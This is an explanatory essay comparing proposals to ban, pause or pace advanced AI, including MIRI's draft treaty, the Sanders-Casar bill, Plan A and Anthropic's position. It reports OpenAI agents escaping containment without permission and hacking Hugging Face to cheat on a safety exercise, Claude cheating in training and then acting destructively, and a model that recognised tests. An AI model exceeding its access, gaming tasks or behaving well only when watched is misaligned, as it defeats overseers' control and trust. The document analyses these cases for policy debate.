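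These limits are much stricter than the phrase "ban on superintelligence" suggests. OpenAI has not published the compute used to train GPT-4, released in March 2023, but outside researchers estimate about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 20 times the ban's threshold of 10²⁴. Two open models from 2025 would also exceed the threshold, DeepSeek-R1 by a factor of four and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B by a factor of five. The draft restricts new training, so people could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and setting the limit too high could be fatal.

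They would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. In heavy use at low precision, each performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 would take about a week to reach the approval threshold of 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴. The owner of a small private cluster could therefore evade the approval rule fairly easily, but could break the ban only slowly.

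Limits on chips don't stop people from finding better algorithms, so the draft restricts research too. The coalition would prohibit work that advances general AI or makes cheating harder to detect, but exempt narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the forbidden research, few enough for governments to interview. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. An unfamiliar algorithm in one of these runs would probably mean that someone had done forbidden research.

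### The bill in Congress

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled the bill on 23 September. Their announcement, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cites a July incident at OpenAI in which more than 1,000 AI agents reached the internet without permission and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the agents were taking part in a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment. The incident is good evidence that a leading lab can fail to contain its current systems, but weaker evidence about what goals a superintelligence would pursue, because these agents were cheating at a task people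 had given them.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI. It defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Because "match" includes AGI, the bill is closer to Aguirre's plan than its title implies. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would submit plans before development and need approval before public release. Offenders could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

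A broader clause prohibits any system with a "precursor" trait, one that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, including the ability to deceive people, to help design weapons of mass destruction and to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors' own press release attributes some of these abilities to today's models. If the sponsors are right about the models, their bill would outlaw products now on sale, even though Casar says it would not pause all AI. Supporters could reply that a law meant to stop developers before they reach superintelligence has to cover systems that might get them there. That is a fair defence of a broad clause, but not of one that leaves a company unsure whether it is committing a crime. Reason notes that the penalties cover reckless violations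 as well as intentional ones.

The bill has little chance in the present Congress, as Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, though its supporters include current employees of AI companies, among them a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. Some people who share the sponsors' worries do not support it. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) calls for a federal AI agency and might accept a pause of several years, but opposes a permanent, unilateral ban. The six-month estimate from Scher and colleagues supports his objection to a unilateral ban. The sponsors answer that the bill also directs the government to seek a worldwide ban and to use export controls in the meantime.

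A narrower law may be more likely to pass. On 29 September, Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) reported that Representative Ro Khanna would introduce a bill that included a temporary ban on recursive AI. In November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which he thought might win Republican votes.

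Such a law would need to define recursive self-improvement. Reason found that the broader bill mentions the term only once, without defining it. A ban on all AI assistance would stop engineers from using coding tools they rely on every day. A ban on research without people would be easy to satisfy by having somebody click "approve". *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) considers a rule of the second kind, that no AI should improve itself or other AIs without explicit human approval and assistance, but concedes that the criteria for meaningful approval are unclear. Among other safeguards, it recommends that developers have tools to catch AI agents misusing compute inside the company, and that they keep a thorough understanding of how their systems are trained and tested. Without that understanding, engineers cannot supervise the experiments they approve.

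The think tank IFP proposes thresholds instead of a ban. Its approach, "pacing", would specify which kinds of automated AI research carry severe risks and how much of it is too much. Past that point, companies would have incentives to move compute and talent to other work, such as deploying existing AI more widely. If the danger never came, pacing would do less harm than a prohibition, but somebody would still have to measure the automation accurately and in time.

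### Better algorithms

A compute cap limits the size of a training run, but the danger comes from what the model can do, and better algorithms produce more capable models with the same compute. One reader of *A Narrow Path* considered this the plan's main weakness. Scher and colleagues agree, and add that a single invention can outpace the historical trend, in which the compute needed for a given result falls to a third each year. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required compute to about a seventh.

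At the historical rate, a result that takes 10²⁴ FLOP now would take 10²⁴/3³, or about 4 × 10²² FLOP, three years from now. The 16 unmonitored chips that now need two years to produce it would then need less than a month. After ten years it would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and one chip could produce it in an afternoon. The trend may not last that long, but people designing a 20-year ban cannot assume that it will end.

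One reply is to lower the cap as algorithms improve, as Aguirre's agency would. That would work for a few years, but then the agency would have to regulate ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider perhaps impossible and certainly wrong. Their own reply is the ban on research, which would slow the improvement in algorithms. If it cut progress from threefold to 1.2-fold a year, then after ten years the computing power required would fall only to about a sixth of its original level. So the restrictions would be worth having even if they missed some researchers, but they would have to slow the field enormously, and a single leaked discovery could undo years of success.

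This reply is harder to sustain when AI systems do the research, because governments can interview people but not copies of a model. Scher and colleagues at MIRI thought in late 2025 that their draft agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but they warned that controls on running models would also be needed once an AI could automate much of AI development. A year later, according to Reason, the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, mostly because AI was helping with the research. If that estimate is right, an agreement that governs only training may already be too weak, and any version strong enough to work would be more intrusive than MIRI's draft.

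### The cost of waiting

IFP says a slowdown might delay economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases. Aguirre accepts that cures would take longer and calls this "a real cost". He argues that tool AI would still deliver most of the benefits, because medicine already has plenty of talented scientists who could use better tools. The Claude experiment is some evidence against him, since it suggests that the combination he would prohibit may do some kinds of research much faster than people. But the experiment used a well-defined computing problem, so its result may not apply to clinical trials.

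Aguirre's other reply is that waiting would delay the benefits, whereas rushing may lose everything. He says almost everyone would still share in the rewards, but that depends on how long the wait is. About 60 million people die each year, so some 1.2 billion would die during a 20-year ban. A 10% chance of killing everyone now alive is an expected loss of about 800 million lives. If the ban removed that risk entirely, it would save lives on balance unless superintelligence could have prevented two-thirds of all deaths over the same 20 years. If the risk were only 1%, preventing about 7% of deaths would be enough to outweigh it.

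This calculation leaves out a great deal, including future generations, which favour waiting, and a large extension of human life, which would favour moving faster. But it shows that the size of the risk matters more to the decision than the number of benefits. People who put the risk at one in ten and people who put it at one in a thousand will not agree about a ban, however carefully it is drafted.

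### Who ends the ban

Scher and colleagues suggest lifting restrictions when alignment researchers have a record of success over many years, experts agree that the researchers' methods would work on superintelligence, and governments have strong controls on misuse. A single, globally monitored project would then proceed cautiously. World leaders could add conditions, such as progress on unemployment and on the concentration of power. *A Narrow Path* relies on a mature science of intelligence to show when it is safe to continue. The Sanders and Casar bill would end its pause when the new department has rules in place, but its ban on superintelligence would remain until Congress repealed it.

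None of these tests would settle the matter by itself. Success in aligning weaker systems might not carry over to stronger ones, so the evidence would never directly cover superintelligence, and a cautious official could keep asking for another decade. The ban could just as easily end too early. Under the MIRI draft, an executive council that begins with only the United States and China would govern the agreement. The two countries might decide that the ban had served its purpose as soon as both expected to profit from ending it, whatever the researchers said.

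Scher and colleagues answer the first worry by arguing that governments should be ready for a ban to last decades, because nobody knows how hard alignment is, but can end it sooner if the problem proves easy. They also expect that leaders may have to weigh the danger of a secret project abroad against the danger of dropping the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. They offer less in answer to the second worry. The tens of thousands of people who signed the statement against superintelligence in late 2025 asked for "strong public buy-in" as well as scientific consensus before anyone proceeds, which would at least give people outside the council a say. The MIRI draft does not list public consent among its suggested conditions for lifting the ban.

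## Slow down under a verified deal between the United States and China

Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China hold AI roughly where it is, for decades if necessary. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting team led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wants the two countries to let AI advance under joint supervision and to build superintelligence around 2040. The team published this proposal, Plan A, in July 2026 as a year-by-year scenario called *AI 2040*.

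The earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, was a forecast in which the race between AI companies ended in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Plan A is "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". It describes what the American government should do and then tries to predict the consequences. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and contributed to Plan A, explains that the United States makes only good choices in the scenario, while every other country behaves as it normally would, which includes trying to thwart the United States when it would benefit from doing so.

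The authors consider Plan A open but unlikely. Individually, they put its chance at between 3% and 15%, according to Friedman in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, reports that they give 25% to 50% to their Plan D, in which the race continues. They wrote a scenario because they think most AI policies don't hold up when someone tries to describe, in plausible detail, how those policies would succeed. Larsen (2026), one of the authors, says in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* that nobody has publicly worked through a rival plan in nearly as much depth.

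### From the deal to superintelligence

In the scenario, a series of alarming advances in the late 2020s convinces American leaders that they have lost control of events. They cannot slow their own companies without letting China pass them, so the President proposes joint regulation, and in 2029 the two countries agree. Neither trusts the other, so the deal has to be worth keeping even for a country that expects its rival to cheat as much as it can.

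The United States and China begin by controlling the supply of new chips. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, can design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories can make them. These companies and factories are all in the two countries or in countries that depend on one of them. The two governments order the firms to supply only licensed customers, and inspectors from both sides check the shipments.

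Finding the chips that already exist is somewhat harder. Most are in data centres that are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a power plant produces. Kokotajlo estimated that about 99% of compute is in large data centres that countries could declare, in a July 2026 interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarised for the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Investigators could find most of the rest through sales records. The authors estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips.

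Both countries then move their chips into licensed data centres, where the other side's auditors install equipment that shows what the chips are doing. Alexander thinks this equipment could be ready in one or two years. In August 2026, *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) described a small group of engineers working on it. They had not finished by 1 December, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a summary by a self-described non-expert. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean switching data centres off and relying on inspectors and satellites. The new equipment would allow the data centres to be switched back on. A deal could therefore start before the equipment was ready, but it would cost far more.

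To deter cheating, each country also makes its data centres easy for the other to destroy. The United States puts nearly all of its data centres in Mongolia, and China puts nearly all of its own in Canada. Each country's chips stop working unless the other keeps sending encrypted permission. The paper calls this "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction.

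Development speeds up again in the early 2030s, under a limit on how capable AI systems may be. Existing companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek still train the models, and both governments raise the limit together and by the same amount. People everywhere can use the resulting systems. Other countries accept the rules in return for access, data centres on their own territory and a share of the wealth. Companies have to publish their research but not their model weights, and dozens catch up with the leaders.

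Most of the progress comes from adding chips, and regulators hold back new algorithms. This is meant to be safer, because a very large model that uses familiar methods can reason in words that people can read, while a smaller one that uses new methods might reason in a form that nobody can follow.

In the scenario, the two countries pause AI development in the mid-2030s, near the level of the best human experts. These AIs might not be fully aligned, so safety depends mainly on containment, with secure data centres and constant monitoring by people and other AIs. The authors do not think containment would hold a superintelligence, so the countries pause before building one. During the pause, they set enormous numbers of expert-level AIs to work on alignment. The first task is to make these AIs trustworthy enough to do the research honestly. After that, the AIs could put in tens of billions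 of researcher-years. Alexander allows about ten years for this stage, though the scenario's dates leave only about five.

A reader in the AI Futures Project's launch discussion doubted that people would still have a choice about handing over power after ten years alongside millions of such AI systems. According to the reply, the plan depends on two assumptions, that containment works up to roughly the level of top experts and that alignment then takes a couple of years. The pause has to last longer if alignment takes more time, and if containment fails sooner, the pause has to come earlier, at whatever level containment does work. The containment assumption is more worrying because developers cannot fully test it until they have systems of almost that ability.

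Around 2040, once people are confident that the AIs are aligned, they give the AIs the final say over nuclear weapons and other means of breaking the deal. People continue to make ordinary policy. An intelligence explosion follows soon afterwards. Without a deal, it would have come ten years earlier, according to the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040*. Alexander explains that the scenario ends this quickly partly for the sake of the story. Once trustworthy AIs can prevent a war or a breach of the deal, waiting does much less harm, and if they ask to wait until 2100 to be sure, people should agree.

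The objection that waiting delays cures and growth is also weaker against Plan A than against a 20-year ban. Alexander expects AIs as capable as human geniuses to cure cancer by 2035 and to make the economy grow so fast that every citizen receives a large dividend.

### How long to wait

The authors fear that going too fast could lead to misaligned AI and social upheaval. They also fear going too slowly, because the deal may collapse, as several arms control treaties have, or a secret project may catch up. Better chips and algorithms would eventually undermine this deal, as they would a compute cap, by making dangerous training possible on computers too small for anyone to monitor. Alexander adds that the world would remain exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which aligned AI could help to prevent.

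Even a small yearly risk of collapse adds up. If the deal has a 3% chance of failing each year, the chance that it has failed after *t* years is 1 − 0.97ᵗ, which is 26% after 10 years, 46% after 20 and 95% after a century. The authors are more pessimistic. Friedman reports that they estimate about a 48% chance of the deal collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. That is roughly 6% a year, which implies a chance of more than 70% over 20 years.

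But every extra year of research makes superintelligence safer. A toy model shows how the two effects trade off. Suppose that superintelligence built today would have a 50% chance of ending in disaster, that every five years of research under the deal halves this risk, and that if the deal collapses, everyone returns to a race with the original 50% risk. If *s* is the chance that the deal survives for *t* years, the total risk is 0.5(1 − *s*) + *s* × 0.5 × 2^(−*t*/5).

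| Planned delay | Risk of disaster if the deal fails at 3% a year | Risk of disaster if it fails at 6% a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 5 years | 29% | 32% |
| 10 years | 22% | 30% |
| 15 years | 22% | 33% |
| 20 years | 25% | 36% |

The best delay is about 12 years in the first case and between eight and nine in the second. These inputs are invented, but they show why someone who expects steady progress on alignment and distrusts treaties would aim for about a decade. If alignment is much harder and research halves the risk only every 20 years, the best delay at a 3% failure rate rises to about 22 years, and the risk is still about 36%. Much of the disagreement between the AI Futures Project and people who want a longer halt is about how quickly research reduces the risk.

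### The missing 1.5%

Alexander assumes that China (or the United States) would hide whatever chips the investigators failed to find and use them to train the most dangerous military AI it could. The AI Futures Project calculates that such a project would need somewhat more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage. This is another reason to finish within a decade or two.

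One reader was baffled that the scenario seems to give a secret Chinese project until about 2044 to reach superintelligence. If the race continued, the leading labs would reach it in 2031, so only about a year's work remains when the deal takes full effect in 2030. The reply in the AI Futures Project's discussion was that compute drives progress and the secret project would have very little. The scenario assumes it has the equivalent of about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips. In early 2029 the world has about 200 million, with around half used for AI research and development, so the secret project has about one two-hundredth of the compute that legitimate researchers had.

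The authors estimate that each tenfold increase in compute speeds up an intelligence explosion about fivefold. By that rule, a secret project with a two-hundredth of the compute would progress about 40 times slower, so a year's work would take 40 years. The authors estimate a much shorter time, presumably because the project would also benefit from better algorithms, including those that others publish. The rule also suggests that the search for hidden chips matters a lot, since a country that hid ten times as many could move about five times as fast.

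A full 1.5% of the world's chips would be 3 million, six times the assumed 500,000. But China has only about 8% of the world's compute before the deal, or 16 million chips, so hiding 500,000 would already be hiding about 3% of its own. The assumption is therefore reasonable for China, though it is less reassuring for the United States, which starts with ten times as much compute.

The larger uncertainty is whether powerful AI will keep needing so much compute. If someone found a far more efficient algorithm, half a million chips might be enough. The authors expect that by 2040 lie detectors and better monitoring would let both sides confirm that no secret project exists. Until those tools exist, each government would have to rely on spies and on the estimate being right.

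### Public research

The authors expect publishing everything to slow cheats down on balance, even though cheats could use what is published, because a company that has to share each discovery with its competitors has less reason to pay for research. Progress would then depend mostly on chips, which inspectors can count. Publication would also let outsiders notice dangerous work and object to it.

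A critic in the launch discussion replied that most advances in AI have come from people giving their ideas away. Google published the transformer, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on it. This critic would restrict advanced research to people with security clearances and put Chinese officials in American labs and American officials in Chinese ones. Another participant objected that if only the two governments knew of an extremely efficient algorithm, each could run it secretly, and the deal would last only while both were too frightened to try. Someone replying on behalf of Plan A added that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to stricter rules if governments had the will and could limit the damage.

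Romeo Dean, one of the six authors, has conceded some limits to what publication can achieve. A participant in the launch discussion described a podcast on which a speaker named Nevin told Dean that the chance to publish attracts researchers, as it did at DeepMind and the early OpenAI. Dean found this compelling and said that "the load-bearing part of the algorithmic slowdown" has to come from regulation.

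Regulators may not be able to supervise algorithmic research effectively. Another reader imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a training dataset that makes its AI more pleasant to use. Academics suspect that the dataset has also made the AI smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because they were worried about a data centre's effect on marine life. By the time it raises the matter with India, companies in Europe and the United States have probably copied the technique. The reader doubted that such supervision could slow algorithmic progress more than twofold, and was far more confident that governments could control chips and factories, which are physical objects.

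### Dry tinder

A failed deal could leave the world worse off than no deal. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that compute would keep growing under Plan A, so an intelligence explosion would be faster if the deal later failed. Total compute grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and about 100-fold again by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion five times faster, one that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

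Prohibited algorithms would make matters worse because companies publish them, so a country that broke the deal could start using them all at once. By then dozens of companies would also have the chips and knowledge to start an intelligence explosion, and each government would have to wonder whether another project was about to start one.

How much harm a faster race after a failed deal would do depends on what would have happened without the deal. As Forethought points out, someone who thinks the present race has a 99% chance of killing everyone loses almost nothing if a later race is faster. There is much more to lose for someone who puts the risk at 10% and thinks a shortage of compute would have prevented an intelligence explosion. In the toy model with a 3% yearly failure rate, raising the risk after a collapse from 50% to 80% shortens the best delay from about 12 years to nine and raises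 the lowest achievable risk from 22% to 30%.

Mutually assured compute destruction is the proposed answer to this problem, but Forethought doubts that it would work. Inspectors might take days to detect a violation, and by then the intelligence explosion could be over. The violator might have disabled the shutdown mechanism in its chips or sent troops to guard its data centres. Above all, the other government might not want to retaliate.

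Here the comparison with nuclear weapons weakens the case for Plan A. Under nuclear deterrence, each country holds back because the other would strike back, whereas Plan A needs a country to strike first when it sees a violation, knowing it will lose its own data centres in return. To stop the violator from rebuilding, it would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by the late 2030s might be most of the physical economy. A president under pressure from every major company could easily hesitate for a few days.

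Forethought suggests that the decision to bomb data centres might be left to highly reliable AI systems, which would act without human approval. This would remove the hesitation, but also the last chance for a person to notice a false alarm.

### Shutting down, or building fewer chips

The simplest way to avoid a stock of dangerous chips is not to build them. The authors call a global shutdown of AI development, Plan S, a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A". They mainly object that the shutdown would probably break down eventually and the race would resume, with less useful work done in the meantime. Several people in the launch discussion proposed ways to make a breakdown less dangerous.

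| Plan | Compute | Algorithms | If the deal fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Grows about 10,000-fold from 2030 to 2040 | Public, but regulators slow them | An explosion could take days or less |
| Limits on chip supply ("Plan A*") | Grows little | Keep improving, more slowly | Scarce chips limit the speed of the race |
| Plan S | Could keep growing unless the deal forbids it | Development stops | The race resumes, perhaps with more chips |
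| Plan S without a chip industry | Shrinks as chips wear out | Development stops | Rebuilding takes perhaps 10 to 20 years |

A contributor to the discussion proposed the second option, Plan A*, and thought that heavy restrictions on chips might gain 15 to 30 years by themselves. Forethought also leans toward halting the growth of compute, at least at first, and letting AI improve slowly through better software. Software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do, and the models might be harder to understand. But a government that starts with few chips can add more later if software proves too dangerous, while a huge stock of chips would be very hard to destroy. This is a good argument for starting with software while nobody knows whether the threat of destruction would work, though it is weaker if one efficient algorithm could let a secret project win.

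The most drastic variant would destroy many existing chips, the factories that make them and the lithography machines that print their circuits. Its supporters expect that even an all-out effort to rebuild would take 10 to 20 years. China's experience gives this estimate some support. A reader noted that China had been trying to build the most advanced type of lithography machine since about 2019, and that its prototype had not produced a working chip by the end of 2025. China had help from former employees of the Dutch manufacturer ASML, and rebuilding would probably take longer if such people had been dispersed.

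The AI Futures Project's side replied that the variant might be as good as Plan A or better, but that secret projects would become more dangerous. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips would matter little next to Plan A's vast legal data centres, but it might be enough to win in a world that had destroyed nearly all its other chips. The variant's proposer answered that governments frightened enough to blow up their own factories would be unlikely to start such a project, and that spies would have a better than 70% chance of finding one. Even a secret superintelligence would have to build its factories and armies from almost nothing, in full view.

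This argument reflects a disagreement about what a long delay is for. The same proposer thinks the world will probably become more peaceful on its own, and that by 2126 the great powers might be as friendly as France and Germany are now. If so, the yearly chance of collapse would fall over time, and waiting a century would be less reckless than the 95% figure implies. Others would use the time to make people more intelligent, through genetic selection or editing, before attempting superintelligence. One critic replied that a large improvement across the population would take at least 40 years, and that smarter people might race faster.

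### Who would sign, and who would decide

Verification lets a government check what its rival is doing, but it doesn't make either government want the deal. Friedman's main objection is that a scenario meant to test a policy cannot just assume the political change the policy depends on. Alexander replies that political change happens in crises and favours whoever has a plausible plan ready. That is a good reason to write Plan A down now, but it doesn't make the first step any more likely.

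Plan A argues that China would agree because its leaders have the same fears about AI as American leaders and, since China is behind, an enforced tie would suit them. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* questions whether they would see it this way. It puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and points out that China is ahead in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else. A rising power may not believe that a gap of a few months could ruin it. One Plan A author conceded that this would weaken China's motive, but replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. However, both countries have to want a deal at the same time, and whichever is ahead has to fear the race more than it values winning.

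The United States would give up much of its lead. Its share of the world's compute would fall from about 80% before the agreement to 35% by 2040, while China's would rise from 8% to 20%. China would also have all the published algorithms. If the deal then failed and nobody destroyed any data centres, the American advantage would have shrunk from ten to one to less than two to one. If both sides carried out their threat to destroy data centres, chips that each country had kept in storage would restore the old ratio, but China would keep what it had learned. Forethought fears that a Chinese victory would produce a single global dictator, but judges that Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it increases the risk of such a dictatorship.

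Unequal growth could upset the balance too. In Alexander's example, the American economy grows at 150% a year while China's grows at 100%. After ten years, the ratio of the American economy to China's would have risen by a factor of (2.5/2)¹⁰, or about nine. The proposal would confine such rapid growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor, so the two governments would have to agree about factories and robots as well as AI.

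The United States and China would also need a way to settle disputes, and Plan A does not provide one. In its scenario for 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after release, which would be very profitable but would undermine the safety checks developers make before release. American regulators want to ban it, but Chinese regulators do not. The President calls Xi Jinping, they shout and threaten each other, and Xi gives way on condition that the United States accepts the same ban. The critic calls this half a deal, since international agreements normally exist to replace contests of strength with rules, and asks whether the plan is to have regular confrontations like the Cuban Missile Crisis.

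An author replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better procedure if anyone proposed one. The author added that even without one, open research and the threat of mutual destruction would improve on the present race. The critic doubts that a better procedure would be easy to find, because a tie-breaking rule that satisfied either Washington or Beijing would probably be unacceptable to the other.

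The lack of rules also makes the deal harder to sign. Each leader would accept a definite danger, that a rival could wreck the country's economy, to avoid an uncertain one. A country that depended less on AI might carry out the threat to gain an advantage, and an unstable leader might do it for no good reason. Radar can show both sides that nuclear missiles are in the air, but the sign of a forbidden intelligence explosion might be a disputed judgement by a panel of experts. Two governments that already distrust each other would have to decide within days whether to believe it.

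## Keep building, with safeguards and an agreed way to slow down

A ban or a treaty needs governments to act, and until they do, the labs set their own pace. Anthropic has published the fullest argument for continuing to build. Its leaders think AI more capable than any person is probably a few years away at most, that somebody will build it whether or not Anthropic does, and that safeguards can keep it under control. They also want a way for everyone to slow down together in case the safeguards don't keep up with the technology.

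### Five risks and the case for optimism

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), asks readers to imagine that a country of 50 million people appears in about 2027. Each of them is more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, and the country takes ten steps in the time others need for one. A national security adviser would have five worries:

- the country might have hostile aims of its own;
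- terrorists or disturbed loners might use its people to kill on a huge scale;
- a dictator or a company might control it and use it to seize power;
- even if it traded peacefully, it might put most people out of work or concentrate wealth in a few hands;
- the flood of new technology might destabilise societies in ways nobody foresaw.

Amodei thinks "our odds are good" if people act decisively and carefully. He argues this most fully about the risk that AI develops hostile aims. He disputes the pessimists' argument that a system trained on many different tasks will learn that power helps with nearly all of them, and so will seek power over people. He considers this argument vague and says its supporters mistake it for proof. In his account, a model learns many humanlike characters from its training text, and later training selects among them rather than producing a system that single-mindedly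 pursues one goal. He concludes that theory alone doesn't show that a takeover is inevitable or even probable, though a model could still turn out paranoid, violent or power-hungry.

One of Anthropic's experiments supports both Amodei's hope and his worry. Researchers told Claude not to cheat, then trained it in environments where cheating was possible. It cheated, and went on to behave destructively in other ways, as though it had taken on the character of a bad person. The researchers fixed this by instead telling Claude to cheat whenever it could, explaining that this would help them understand the environments. The fix was simple, but few people would have guessed it. Amodei thinks training probably contains a vast number of such traps, some of which people may notice too late.

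So he wants several defences at once. Anthropic trains Claude on a "constitution", a document that explains the values it should follow. Its researchers also examine the model's internal workings for signs of deception, monitor the model in use and publish the faults they find. The company supports laws that make other labs disclose theirs. Three safeguards that each miss one dangerous fault in ten would together miss one in a thousand if their misses were independent, but still one in ten if they all missed the same faults.

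Amodei himself gives a reason to worry about shared failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could sometimes tell when it was being tested, and a model behaved worse after researchers altered its internals so that it no longer treated a test as a test. A model that behaves well only when observed could pass any number of behavioural tests. Examining a model's internals is the safeguard least exposed to this problem.

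The essay is less reassuring about the other risks. To stop people from using Claude to make biological weapons, Anthropic runs classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous answers. For some models, these classifiers account for close to 5% of the cost of answering users. A rival could save that money by not running them, so Amodei thinks the law may have to require such protections. He also predicts that AI could displace half of entry-level office work within one to five years. He proposes better data, more philanthropy and progressive taxes, but admits that these are only ways to gain time. He hopes AI will then help people restructure the economy, but doesn't say how.

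Amodei calls stopping, or even slowing substantially, "fundamentally untenable". The recipe for powerful AI is simple enough that others would soon follow it. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian governments would carry on, and nobody can enforce a promise from them to stop. He would instead deny China advanced chips and the machines that make them. This might give the democracies a lead of a few years, until China could make its own, and they could use some of that lead to build more carefully.

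Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. This suggests that the American lead so far leaves little time for delay. Export controls would have to hold China back much more before American labs could delay for long without losing their lead.

### The option to pause

Favaro and Clark address the missing enforcement in their June 2026 post for Anthropic, which describes three possible futures. In one, progress stalls, perhaps because chips and electricity run short or because scaling up does not produce good scientific judgement. They think this is unlikely because no ability they can measure has levelled off.

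They think the evidence favours another future, in which AI does most of the work of AI research while people choose the direction and judge the results. The human part then limits the pace, as described by Amdahl's law in computer science. If people keep a share *h* of the work and machines do the rest instantly, research can go at most 1/*h* times as fast. That is 10 times as fast if people keep a tenth of the work, and 50 times if they keep a fiftieth. Anthropic has already met this limit in a small way, because its staff cannot review code as fast as Claude produces it.

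The remaining future is full recursive self-improvement, at a pace that depends on compute and better algorithms. Favaro and Clark say this is not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. They are least certain about what would happen to alignment in this future. They conclude that the world should have the option to slow or pause, and that a credible pause would need three things:

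- several well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in more than one country, agree to stop under the same conditions;
- each of them can verify that the others have stopped;
- the agreement specifies what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

One lab could pause immediately, but they think this would achieve much less. It would change which lab leads without starting the wider deliberation they want, and everyone might be less safe if the least cautious developers caught up.

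In the post, Anthropic also says it expects that it would slow down or pause if the other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by pressing on whatever the others do. Anthropic's conditional promise instead fits an assurance game, in which a player presses on only out of fear that the others will. Verification alone can solve an assurance game, but a prisoner's dilemma also requires penalties for cheating. Favaro and Clark say that the incentive to defect quietly is "enormous", so they evidently don't expect every developer to share Anthropic's stated preference.

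The post is more hopeful about a joint pause than Amodei's essay was in January. The two are consistent if his only objection was the lack of enforcement, because his company now wants to help create that enforcement. But the export controls he favors are meant to let democracies "comfortably beat" the autocracies, while a joint pause needs Chinese developers to agree. Plan A argues that a country that is behind would welcome an enforced tie, but Beijing may be less interested in a pause that preserves an American lead.

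### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, days after the news that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading labs published a joint letter called "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the list from that day has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The named signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped shape its language.

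The signatories' only request is that the US government support international work on technical and institutional tools that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI development becomes automated. They say that labs may soon automate AI research, that progress might then be too fast for people to understand or control the results, and that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone.

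They do not ask anyone to slow down now, and they do not say what should trigger a slowdown, how long it should last or who should decide. They make no promises on behalf of their employers and never mention extinction.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a count showing that about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's had signed the letter. These shares are small, so the seniority of the signatories is more striking than their number.

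The request was modest enough that people with quite different aims signed it. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thinks the world may urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban in the near future. A colleague who posts as viemccoy opposes stopping and promises to fight any permanent pause. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, does not know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary but says it would be negligent not to have a plan for one. All three support preparing a way to slow down, but they would probably disagree over any proposal to use it.

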